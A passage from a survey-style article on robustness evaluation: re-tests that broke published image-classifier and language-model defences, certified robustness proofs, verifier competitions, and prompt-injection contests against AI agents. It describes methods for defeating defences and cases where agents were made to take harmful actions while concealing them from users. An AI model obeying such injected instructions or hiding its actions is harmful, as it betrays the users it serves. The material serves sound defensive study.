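| 4 | right | right | wrong | no |
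| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | no |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

A tester who reports the most successful single attack will publish a robust accuracy of 60%. But an attacker can try all three on each input and keep whichever works, which leaves one right answer in five. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this lower figure,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a}\;\mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i],$$

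where $a(x_i)$ is input $i$ as altered by attack $a$, and the minimum runs over all the attacks. The 20% is still only an upper bound, because a fourth attack might succeed on input 1.

### Nine defences from one conference

In 2018 ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted nine papers that claimed robustness against white-box attacks without proving it. Athalye and colleagues re-tested all nine defences within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. They used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Six defences failed completely and a seventh failed in part. The table below gives some of the results, on CIFAR-10 unless it names another dataset.

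| Defence | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

Only two papers' claims survived, and both defences were forms of adversarial training. One was the cascade method in the last row, which had a modest reported figure because it was tested with a strong attack. The other was the method of Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which searches for a damaging change to each image at every stage of training. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

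The thermometer results use that same budget. A developer who trusted the published figures would have added thermometer encoding to adversarial training, expecting 80% robust accuracy, and ended up with 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The reported robust accuracy was misleading in the same way that clean accuracy is, because the model with the better score was easier to attack.

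### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing more of their new defences with adaptive attacks. The share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). To find out whether these better-tested defences were robust, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from ICLR and two other leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. They reported the results for all thirteen and found attacks that got past every one.

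| Defence | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

These figures are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where the budget was 0.01. The 43.9% for mixup inference is only 1.4 points above the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defence. Asymmetrical adversarial training was the defence the researchers had expected to survive, because its developers "seemed to have done everything right", but it proved less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

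The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guess. That result was a warning sign, but the paper presented the shape of its accuracy curve as evidence of genuine robustness. The paper's program made unnecessary calculations that disrupted the attack's arithmetic. Removing them and changing the attack's objective brought accuracy below 20%, and more attempts brought it below 5%.

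Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the researchers who proposed each of the thirteen defences. Twelve groups agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences that protect language models against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. They chose the defences to cover a wide range of techniques. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues fitted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

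| Defence | Success rate of fixed attacks | Success rate of fitted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Two other defences that rely on extra training, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed in every case tested. Of four filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs, three let through more than 90% of the attacks and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Attacks on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

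These rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's test procedure, and the procedures differ. But those differences cannot explain increases this large. The researchers also checked every successful attack by hand, because the programs that usually grade a model's answers can be fooled.

Researchers tested language model defences less rigorously than earlier defences for image classifiers. By 2020, nearly all new image classifier defences faced adaptive attacks, but most language model defences were tested with either a fixed list of old attacks or general-purpose attacks run with little computing power.

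### Why the first tests missed the failures

Some defences made errors harder to find without removing them. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the model's gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of on/off digits, so that with ten digits 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Most tiny changes in brightness leave all the digits unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction, although a slightly larger change can still flip a digit and lead to a wrong answer. The defence's designers built a special attack for these digits, which left the model with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by replacing the digits with a smooth approximation when calculating the direction and using the real model for everything else.

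They call this problem obfuscated gradients and found it in seven of the nine ICLR defences. Randomness can also cause it. If a model resizes each picture at random before classifying it, the best direction for one size may be wrong for the next. Xie and colleagues, who proposed the resizing defence, thought that an attack covering many more of the random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices, which was enough to reduce accuracy to 0%. This held even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the altered picture ten times out of ten.

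Other tests used attacks fixed in advance. Much of the paper on mixup inference considers an attacker who does not know about the defence. The model scored 63.4% against that attacker, almost 20 points more than in the re-test. A collection of old attacks has the same weakness as the old spam in a filter's test set, because the attacks were designed for earlier models.

An attack designed for a specific defence can still optimise the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class, and an attacker only has to fool the detector for one wrong class. The attack in the original paper could raise the scores of all the detectors together, which need not change the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, and accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%.

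The simplest mistake was stopping the attack too early. The original evaluation of the ensemble diversity defence used several attacks, but some were nearly identical and took only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% when they attacked each picture three times. Adding a very different attack brought it to 5%, and repeating that attack brought it to 0%. All of these tools already existed, so they concluded that the problem was how researchers ran their tests, not a lack of techniques.

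A weak attack does more harm if developers also use it for training, because the model learns to resist only that attack. A network of the kind used in the ME-Net defence reaches over 40% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone, but it reached 32% when adversarial training was combined with ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture.

### Checks that can expose a weak attack

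In 2019, Carlini and colleagues drew up a checklist for robustness evaluations, based on mistakes they had seen. Several of the checks compare two attacks, one of which should do at least as well as the other. An attacker who knows the whole model can do anything that a less informed attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box attack must be missing some of the model's errors. In the original paper on thermometer encoding, the white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while a black-box attack using images made to fool a different model left only 67%.

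An attack that takes many steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step, and random changes should not find errors that a directed search misses. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference; if it does, the attack had not finished. Testers can also switch off parts of the defence to see whether the attack then works, or try a new attack on a model they already know to be weak.

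These checks are meant to catch bad tests. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could pass every item, while Madry's form of adversarial training, one of the strongest defences then known, fails some. They advise developers to publish their code and trained model so that others can attack it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as evaluating their security. Sotgiu and colleagues add that a test should show how strong an attack must be before the defence fails, which is more useful than a list of attacks the defence withstood.

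Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, the standard test behind RobustBench's rankings, in 2020. It needs no tuning by hand, and one of its attacks does not use gradients. A standard test rules out many of the old mistakes, such as taking too few steps, and makes results easier to compare. But AutoAttack is fixed in advance, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. For a new defence, especially one that changes how the model calculates its answers, passing AutoAttack is therefore a sensible minimum, but the developer still has to design an attack for it.

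For established defences, the standard test may add little to a simpler one. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, a simple gradient attack with a fixed step size usually comes within one percentage point of RobustBench's combination of attacks. They also found that if the simple attack returns to a change it has already tried, it will repeat the same steps for ever, so the tester can stop it without changing the result. This saves up to 96% of the computation, but the repetition shows only that this one attack has failed. Other researchers have developed indicators of attack failure, which automatically flag problems such as missing gradients.

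### How much the re-tests can show

The re-tested defences were not a random sample. The 2018 group comes closest because it included all nine papers of its kind at one conference, and seven of the nine defences failed. Researchers chose which thirteen defences to re-test in 2020 and which twelve in 2025, so the 100% failure rate in each group does not mean that every defence fails. Even if the thirteen had been a random sample, their all failing would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with about a fifth of all defences withstanding attack.

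Tramèr and colleagues say explicitly that some of the techniques may improve robustness, even though the claims made for them failed. For example, they could not get the network inside ME-Net below 10% accuracy, even with the rest of the defence removed. ME-Net's developers had trained that network only on damaged and reconstructed pictures, without using any attacks.

Adversarial training has survived years of attempts to break it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists it among the defences that withstand adaptive attacks, along with a method with a mathematical guarantee for small changes to the input, but adds that adversarial training becomes harder to apply as models grow. Nasr and colleagues suggest that it works when other training-based defences do not because it generates new attacks against the model throughout training, while the language model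 defences that failed were trained mainly on attacks prepared beforehand.

The people who re-test defences may be much better at attacking models than most real attackers. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three studies, and the third included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how many resources that would take. Practitioners have doubted that such attackers exist. *Ares* (2022), which presents a system for simulating contests between attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which organisations knew about adversarial examples but called the subject "futuristic". The paper attributes this view partly to the unrealistic attackers that most research assumes.

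A re-test by experts may not predict how well a defence works in practice, because a filter that a determined expert can get past may still stop most of the people who try. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for this. But that usefulness does little to support the original claims, because most of those papers said their methods would withstand a well-informed attacker. Nasr and colleagues also argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in a day.

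Deciding what counts as a successful attack is a harder problem. With images the rules are clear, because the attacker can change the image only by a limited amount and the model's answer is either right or wrong. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that progress has been slow even on this "toy" problem. They argue that with language models the problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. A general-purpose model has no single task for a developer to secure, and two people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

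Some defences are easier to test than others. In the test of StruQ, an attack succeeded if it made the model produce one particular phrase, which anyone can check, and the attacks succeeded every time. But a developer who wants to show that a model never gives harmful help has to define harmful help before anyone can look for a counterexample.

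## What a proof of robustness guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change to a given input within the perturbation budget alters the model's answer. It covers every attack on that input that stays within the budget, including those nobody has invented yet. A failed attack doesn't give this guarantee, because another attack might still succeed.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which the tester has such a proof. A model may resist every permitted change to an input without anyone managing to prove it, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound:

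$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \rho(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports results for a small CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The network's clean accuracy is 79.21%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 68.39%. A verification program proved that its answers were both correct and robust for 65.08% of the images. The true robust accuracy must lie between 65.08% and 68.39%. For the 3.3% of images that make up the difference, the attacks found no error and the program found no proof of robustness.

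The gap can be much wider. Melis and colleagues had trained this network to imitate another of the same design that had gone through ordinary adversarial training. The other network did better on clean images (88.67%) and under AutoAttack (72.41%), but the verification program could not certify any of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. These failures show only that the network's robustness is very hard to prove, not that the network is fragile, and ten images are too few to put its certified accuracy at exactly zero.

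The two bounds can also rank models differently. Melis and colleagues compared their method with one from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), using the same set-up for both. The other method's network had 69.97% accuracy under attack and 59.80% certified accuracy, while theirs had 68.38% and 65.20%. The ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust.

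### Carrying a range through the network

To certify an answer, a verifier works out which outputs are possible when the input can be anything within the budget. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ and two neurons,

$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, x - 1),$$

which answers "cat" whenever $a - b$ is above zero. At $x = 2$ the neurons give 2 and 1, so the answer is "cat".

If the attacker can change $x$ by up to 0.25, then $a$ lies between 1.75 and 2.25, and $b$ between 0.75 and 1.25. The difference $a - b$ is at least $1.75 - 1.25 = 0.5$, so the answer is always "cat". This method is called interval bound propagation.

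With a budget of 1, $a$ lies between 1 and 3 and $b$ between 0 and 2. The lower limit on the difference is now $1 - 2 = -1$, so the proof fails. But the difference can never be −1, because $a$ is 1 only when $x$ is 1, and $b$ is 2 only when $x$ is 3. The intervals do not reflect that both neurons depend on the same input. The method can certify this answer only for budgets below 0.5, although no change smaller than 2 would alter it.

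This loss grows with depth because each layer starts from the previous layer's intervals and again treats them as unrelated. If every layer subtracts two quantities that each span the whole incoming interval, the width doubles at each layer. After ten layers the interval is 1,024 times as wide as at the start, and almost any answer seems possible.

Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input. When $x$ is between 1 and 3, $a$ equals $x$ and $b$ equals $x - 1$, so the difference is exactly 1. With a budget of 1.5, $x$ can fall to 0.5, and $b$ no longer follows a single straight line because it is zero below $x = 1$. The verifier can split the problem at that point. For $x$ below 1, the difference is $x$, which is at least 0.5, and for $x$ above 1, the difference is 1. The answer is "cat" in both cases, which completes the proof.

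Given enough time, this splitting, known as branch and bound, always ends in a proof or a counterexample. But each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, and exact verification is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast for every network.

Developers can make the proofs easier by training a network so that its intervals stay narrow. This usually lowers clean accuracy, as it did for the network that Melis and colleagues trained. Surprisingly, networks trained with these crude intervals reach higher certified accuracy than networks trained with more precise bounds. One explanation is that the precise bounds make training harder to optimise.

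Another way to get a bound is to limit how much the network can magnify any change to its input. If the score for "cat" is 3 above the threshold, and a change of size 1 can move it by at most 2, then no change smaller than 1.5 can alter the answer. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a limit for the whole network, but in a deep network the product is often far higher than the true limit. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by using layers that never magnify a change, so the product stays at 1. They built such networks for ImageNet with one to two billion parameters, and report up to 8% more certified accuracy than earlier networks at an ℓ2 budget of 1.

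### A majority vote over noisy copies

A developer can use randomized smoothing without knowing the network's layers. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier that is more stable than the network itself, because a small change to the input hardly affects the collection of noisy copies.

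Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how stable it is. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on each pixel value, $p_A$ the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then no change with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

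can alter the majority answer. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16.

For two classes, the proof asks which network would be easiest to fool. An attacker who changes the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The 1% of copies with the wrong answer do most damage if they all lie beyond a flat cut in the direction of the attack. Even then, the share of copies with the right answer after the attack is

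$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

A change of size 1 leaves the right answer with 63% of the vote, and it keeps its majority until the change reaches 1.16. A network with exactly this flat decision boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

The tester has to estimate $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues first used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to count how often it won. Suppose it won 99,000 times. The sample may overstate $p_A$, so instead of 0.99 the tester uses a cautious lower limit of about 0.989 and assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival class. This reduces the radius to just under 1.15.

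Cohen and colleagues chose the limit so that each input had at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate. Someone who certifies 10,000 images this way should expect up to ten false certificates. The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if the model assigns the same label to all 100,000 copies, the tester can conclude only that $p_A$ is at least about 99.993%, which limits the radius to roughly 3.8 times $\sigma$.

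More noise allows a larger radius but obscures more of the image. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, it had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, so they tested only 500.

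### How much current models can guarantee

Certified accuracy is still low on anything harder than handwritten digits. The table shows some of the best results in recent comparisons. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | Task and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
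| SortNet | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| Wide CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| HyCAS | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.75 | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| HyCAS | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.5 | 72.3% | 32.7% |

The CNN-7 results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Melis and colleagues list the result for SortNet, which is designed to limit how much it magnifies changes in its input. The HyCAS figures are its developers' own, from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). The clean accuracy may come from a version of HyCAS with less noise than the version that produced the certified accuracy beside it. HyCAS also may not hold the ImageNet record. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained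 Latent Spaces* (2026), the leading ImageNet methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. These methods are slow, and the method in that paper runs nine to twelve times faster.

SortNet is the best certified network in the table at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but its clean accuracy is nearly 40 percentage points lower than the RobustBench leader's. Its guarantee covers 40% of the images, while the leader resists known attacks on almost three quarters.

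Limited computing time also lowers certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a wider version of CNN-7 has higher clean accuracy (85.37%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28%) than the standard one. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image and failed to reach a decision on 14% of images for the wider network, against 7% for the standard one. With more time, it might show that the wider network is the more robust of the two.

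### Competitions between verifiers

VNN-COMP has compared verification programs every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property that the outputs should have and a time limit. A program can give a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, because a false proof is much worse than no proof.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. Eleven took part in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. In the main part of the competition it produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It settled 160 of 200 questions about CIFAR-100 networks, but only 38 of 60 about the CNN-7 networks and their wider versions. People who propose questions often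 leave out the easy ones, so these shares don't show how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary inputs.

The programs themselves make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues found that the winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, the fourth-place program gave 94, and an unfinished program in last place gave 955. Five of the thirteen programs gave none, including the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote much of it. To catch such mistakes, the organisers include questions whose answers they already know. They want every program to eventually write out its proofs in a form that a separate program can check.

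### Small networks in aircraft

Proof is most practical for small networks with few inputs and a clear specification. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of possible collisions. Its verification benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. Researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should have. For example, a property might require the network to advise a turn whenever another aircraft is within a certain range of distances and directions.

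Checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 checks. Verifiers once took from seconds to days to complete a check, and left some unfinished. In 2026, three programs completed all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

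These proofs go further than a certified accuracy figure for photographs. An image certificate covers images close to one test image, while a proof of an ACAS Xu property covers every combination of inputs in a region that engineers have chosen, whether or not it appears in a test set. For some control systems with two to six state variables, the competition's questions covered every state the system was allowed to be in, and three programs answered all 12. This can't be done for photographs because nobody can write down which grids of pixels show a cat. Even for aircraft, a proof about one advisory doesn't show that pilots who follow a series of them will avoid a collision.

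### Language models

SafeNLP is the closest to a language model of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe. One of its two networks detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the list. To set the range of inputs, the developers reworded each sentence in several ways and took the smallest box containing all the resulting lists.

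The verifier can prove that the small network gives the same answer for every list of numbers in the box. But it doesn't check the language model that produced the numbers, and another rewording of the question with the same meaning may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

The competition also includes transformers, but they have only two or three layers and classify CIFAR-10 images with about 60% clean accuracy. Verifiers must certify them at an ℓ∞ budget of just 1/255. Research on larger models has started. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on ZonoGPT, whose title describes the work as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models.

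Another difficulty, besides size, is that a proof needs an exact property to establish, such as "the answer stays the same". There is no agreed definition of harmful help, and this hinders a verifier as much as it hinders someone testing a chatbot with attacks.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only changes within its budget, and the norm matters as much as the size. An ℓ2 radius of 1.5, as for HyCAS on ImageNet, covers a large change to a few pixels. But if an attacker changes all 150,528 pixel values equally, it covers a change to each of only $1.5/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 1/255, which is a quarter of the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet. The network may well resist larger changes of this sort, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

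Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that such certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of the whole picture. They don't cover poisoning of the training data either. Developers can certify against other kinds of change, but each certificate covers only the changes it was designed for. *CertMask* (2025), for example, deals with square patches that cover 1% to 3% of an ImageNet picture.

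A model's answers can also be stable but wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, so it can certify all of its answers even though most are wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks that exploit this by moving an input so far into the wrong class that the smoothed classifier certifies the wrong answer for all nearby inputs.

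Certified accuracy on a test set avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers. But once the model is in use, the correct answers are unknown. Suppose the model's answer for a photograph has a certified radius of 1, and an attacker could have changed the photograph by at most 0.5. The original photograph then lies within the radius, so the model would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, and this reasoning fails if the attacker could have made a change larger than 1.

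Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, which is only a sample. If a model's certified accuracy is 65%, an attacker who starts from a random new image of the same kind and stays within the budget should fail at least about 65% of the time. Like clean accuracy, this figure doesn't hold if the attacker can choose the starting image.

Finally, the proof is about a mathematical function that a computer only approximates. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers, which can change the result when two answers are almost tied. Such cases led Ladner and colleagues to require a fixed software version and tighten the rules for checking counterexamples. They accept that this doesn't completely solve the problem.

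With randomized smoothing, the system in use may differ even more from the one in the proof. The certificate is for the exact majority answer, which the system can only estimate from a limited number of noisy copies of the input. When the vote is too close, the system gives no answer. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier gave no answer 12% of the time. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the true majority, but may be able to make the vote so close that the system gives no answer.

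### Is a narrow guarantee worth having?

Cullen and colleagues think certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They worry that people who hear the word "guaranteed" will neglect other precautions. They also warn that certificates can help an attacker narrow the search by showing which changes cannot work. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people who already have trusted access to the model.

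*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argued that narrow guarantees have practical value. A model in a security-critical system should at least resist small changes to its input, even if real attackers have other options. A proof also ends the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security. They object mainly to what they expect people to do with it, and they support that expectation with an argument but no measurements. A developer can reduce the danger by stating the norm, the radius, the clean accuracy and the share of inputs with a certificate, all of which a buyer can check.

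No valid proof could have supported the robust accuracy first claimed for thermometer encoding, which re-tests showed was too high. But a buyer who accepted only certified models would also have to reject most adversarially trained networks, including those that have resisted years of attacks.

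## What human attackers and systems in use show

An AI agent is a language model that acts on someone's behalf, for example by reading email, editing code or spending money. Nobody has the exact specification that a verifier would need to certify one, so developers learn how agents behave under attack mainly by attacking them. Some of the largest collections of attacks come from public contests, which are a form of red teaming: attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

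### Attacking agents for prize money

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that the AI security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 language models in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, the attacker tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000, or roughly one in 29, made an agent break its rules, and this happened with every model in every setting.

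Attackers succeeded more often when they hid instructions in material that the agent would read (27.1% of user sessions) than when they wrote to the agent directly (5.7%).

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on ordinary tests, but its robustness did not improve to match. Longer reasoning improved robustness slightly in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and hardly at all in o3-mini. OpenAI researchers had reported a much stronger effect for their own models.

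*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest with newer models. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models through instructions hidden in outside material. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. The participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two contests had different rules, so the lower rates don't prove that agents had become safer.

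Dziemian and colleagues also compared attack success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so better models tended to be slightly harder to attack. But with only 13 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.55 can't be distinguished from chance, so the contest could have missed a moderate link. Equally capable models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Attacks still succeeded more often against Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, than against the Claude and GPT-5 models.

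The 2025 contest drew far more attempts than the other. Gray Swan has repeated it several times, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls a three-week bounty then under way the "largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date". That description comes from Reflection, one of the bounty's sponsors.

### Counting attempts instead of pixels

For language models, the number of attempts is a more natural measure of attack strength than the size of the change, since each attempt usually costs little and the attacker may need only one success. Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

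$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If the chance $p$ that an attempt succeeds is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If $p$ is 0.1%, that chance falls to 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

A security evaluation curve shows how the share of tasks that remain unbroken changes with the number of attempts, $k$. It can never rise, because a task broken within the first ten attempts still counts as broken after 100.

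Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan test with especially strong attacks. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the first attempt.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

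The measured rate rises more slowly because some tasks are harder to attack than others. If each attempt succeeded 9.4% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, the average success rate would again be 4.7% for one attempt, but only 31% after ten attempts and 50% after 100. By then the attacker would have succeeded on nearly all the vulnerable tasks, and further attempts on the rest would fail. Whenever tasks differ like this, the formula overestimates the effect of repeated attempts.

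Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ideas. Against several models, successes became more frequent between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found an effective approach and others reused it. Chance also affects the results, since a language model can respond differently to the same text. When the researchers repeated successful attacks against the same model, many failed.

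The calculation is different for an attacker who doesn't care which agent they hijack. If one injection reaches 10,000 similar agents and succeeds 0.2% of the time, it will hijack 20 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Success rates in system cards

Some developers now report how often attacks succeed after different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results from the system card for Claude Opus 5. According to TechFeed, the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, other tools and control of a computer screen.

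| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

With one attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures also come from Gray Swan, but from 1,810 attacks collected in two of its 2026 contests, and OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. Sol's rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so a buyer can't directly compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%. If the ratio of Astra's rate to Sol's were the same in Anthropic's test, which isn't guaranteed, Astra's rate there would be about 6%, still three times that of Opus 5.

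OpenAI also attacked Astra with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. These hidden injections succeeded in 0.21% of attempts against Astra, compared with 3.77% against Sol, about an eighteenfold drop. For Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. The tests measure different things, but OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, and a model may well improve most against the kind of attacker it trained with.

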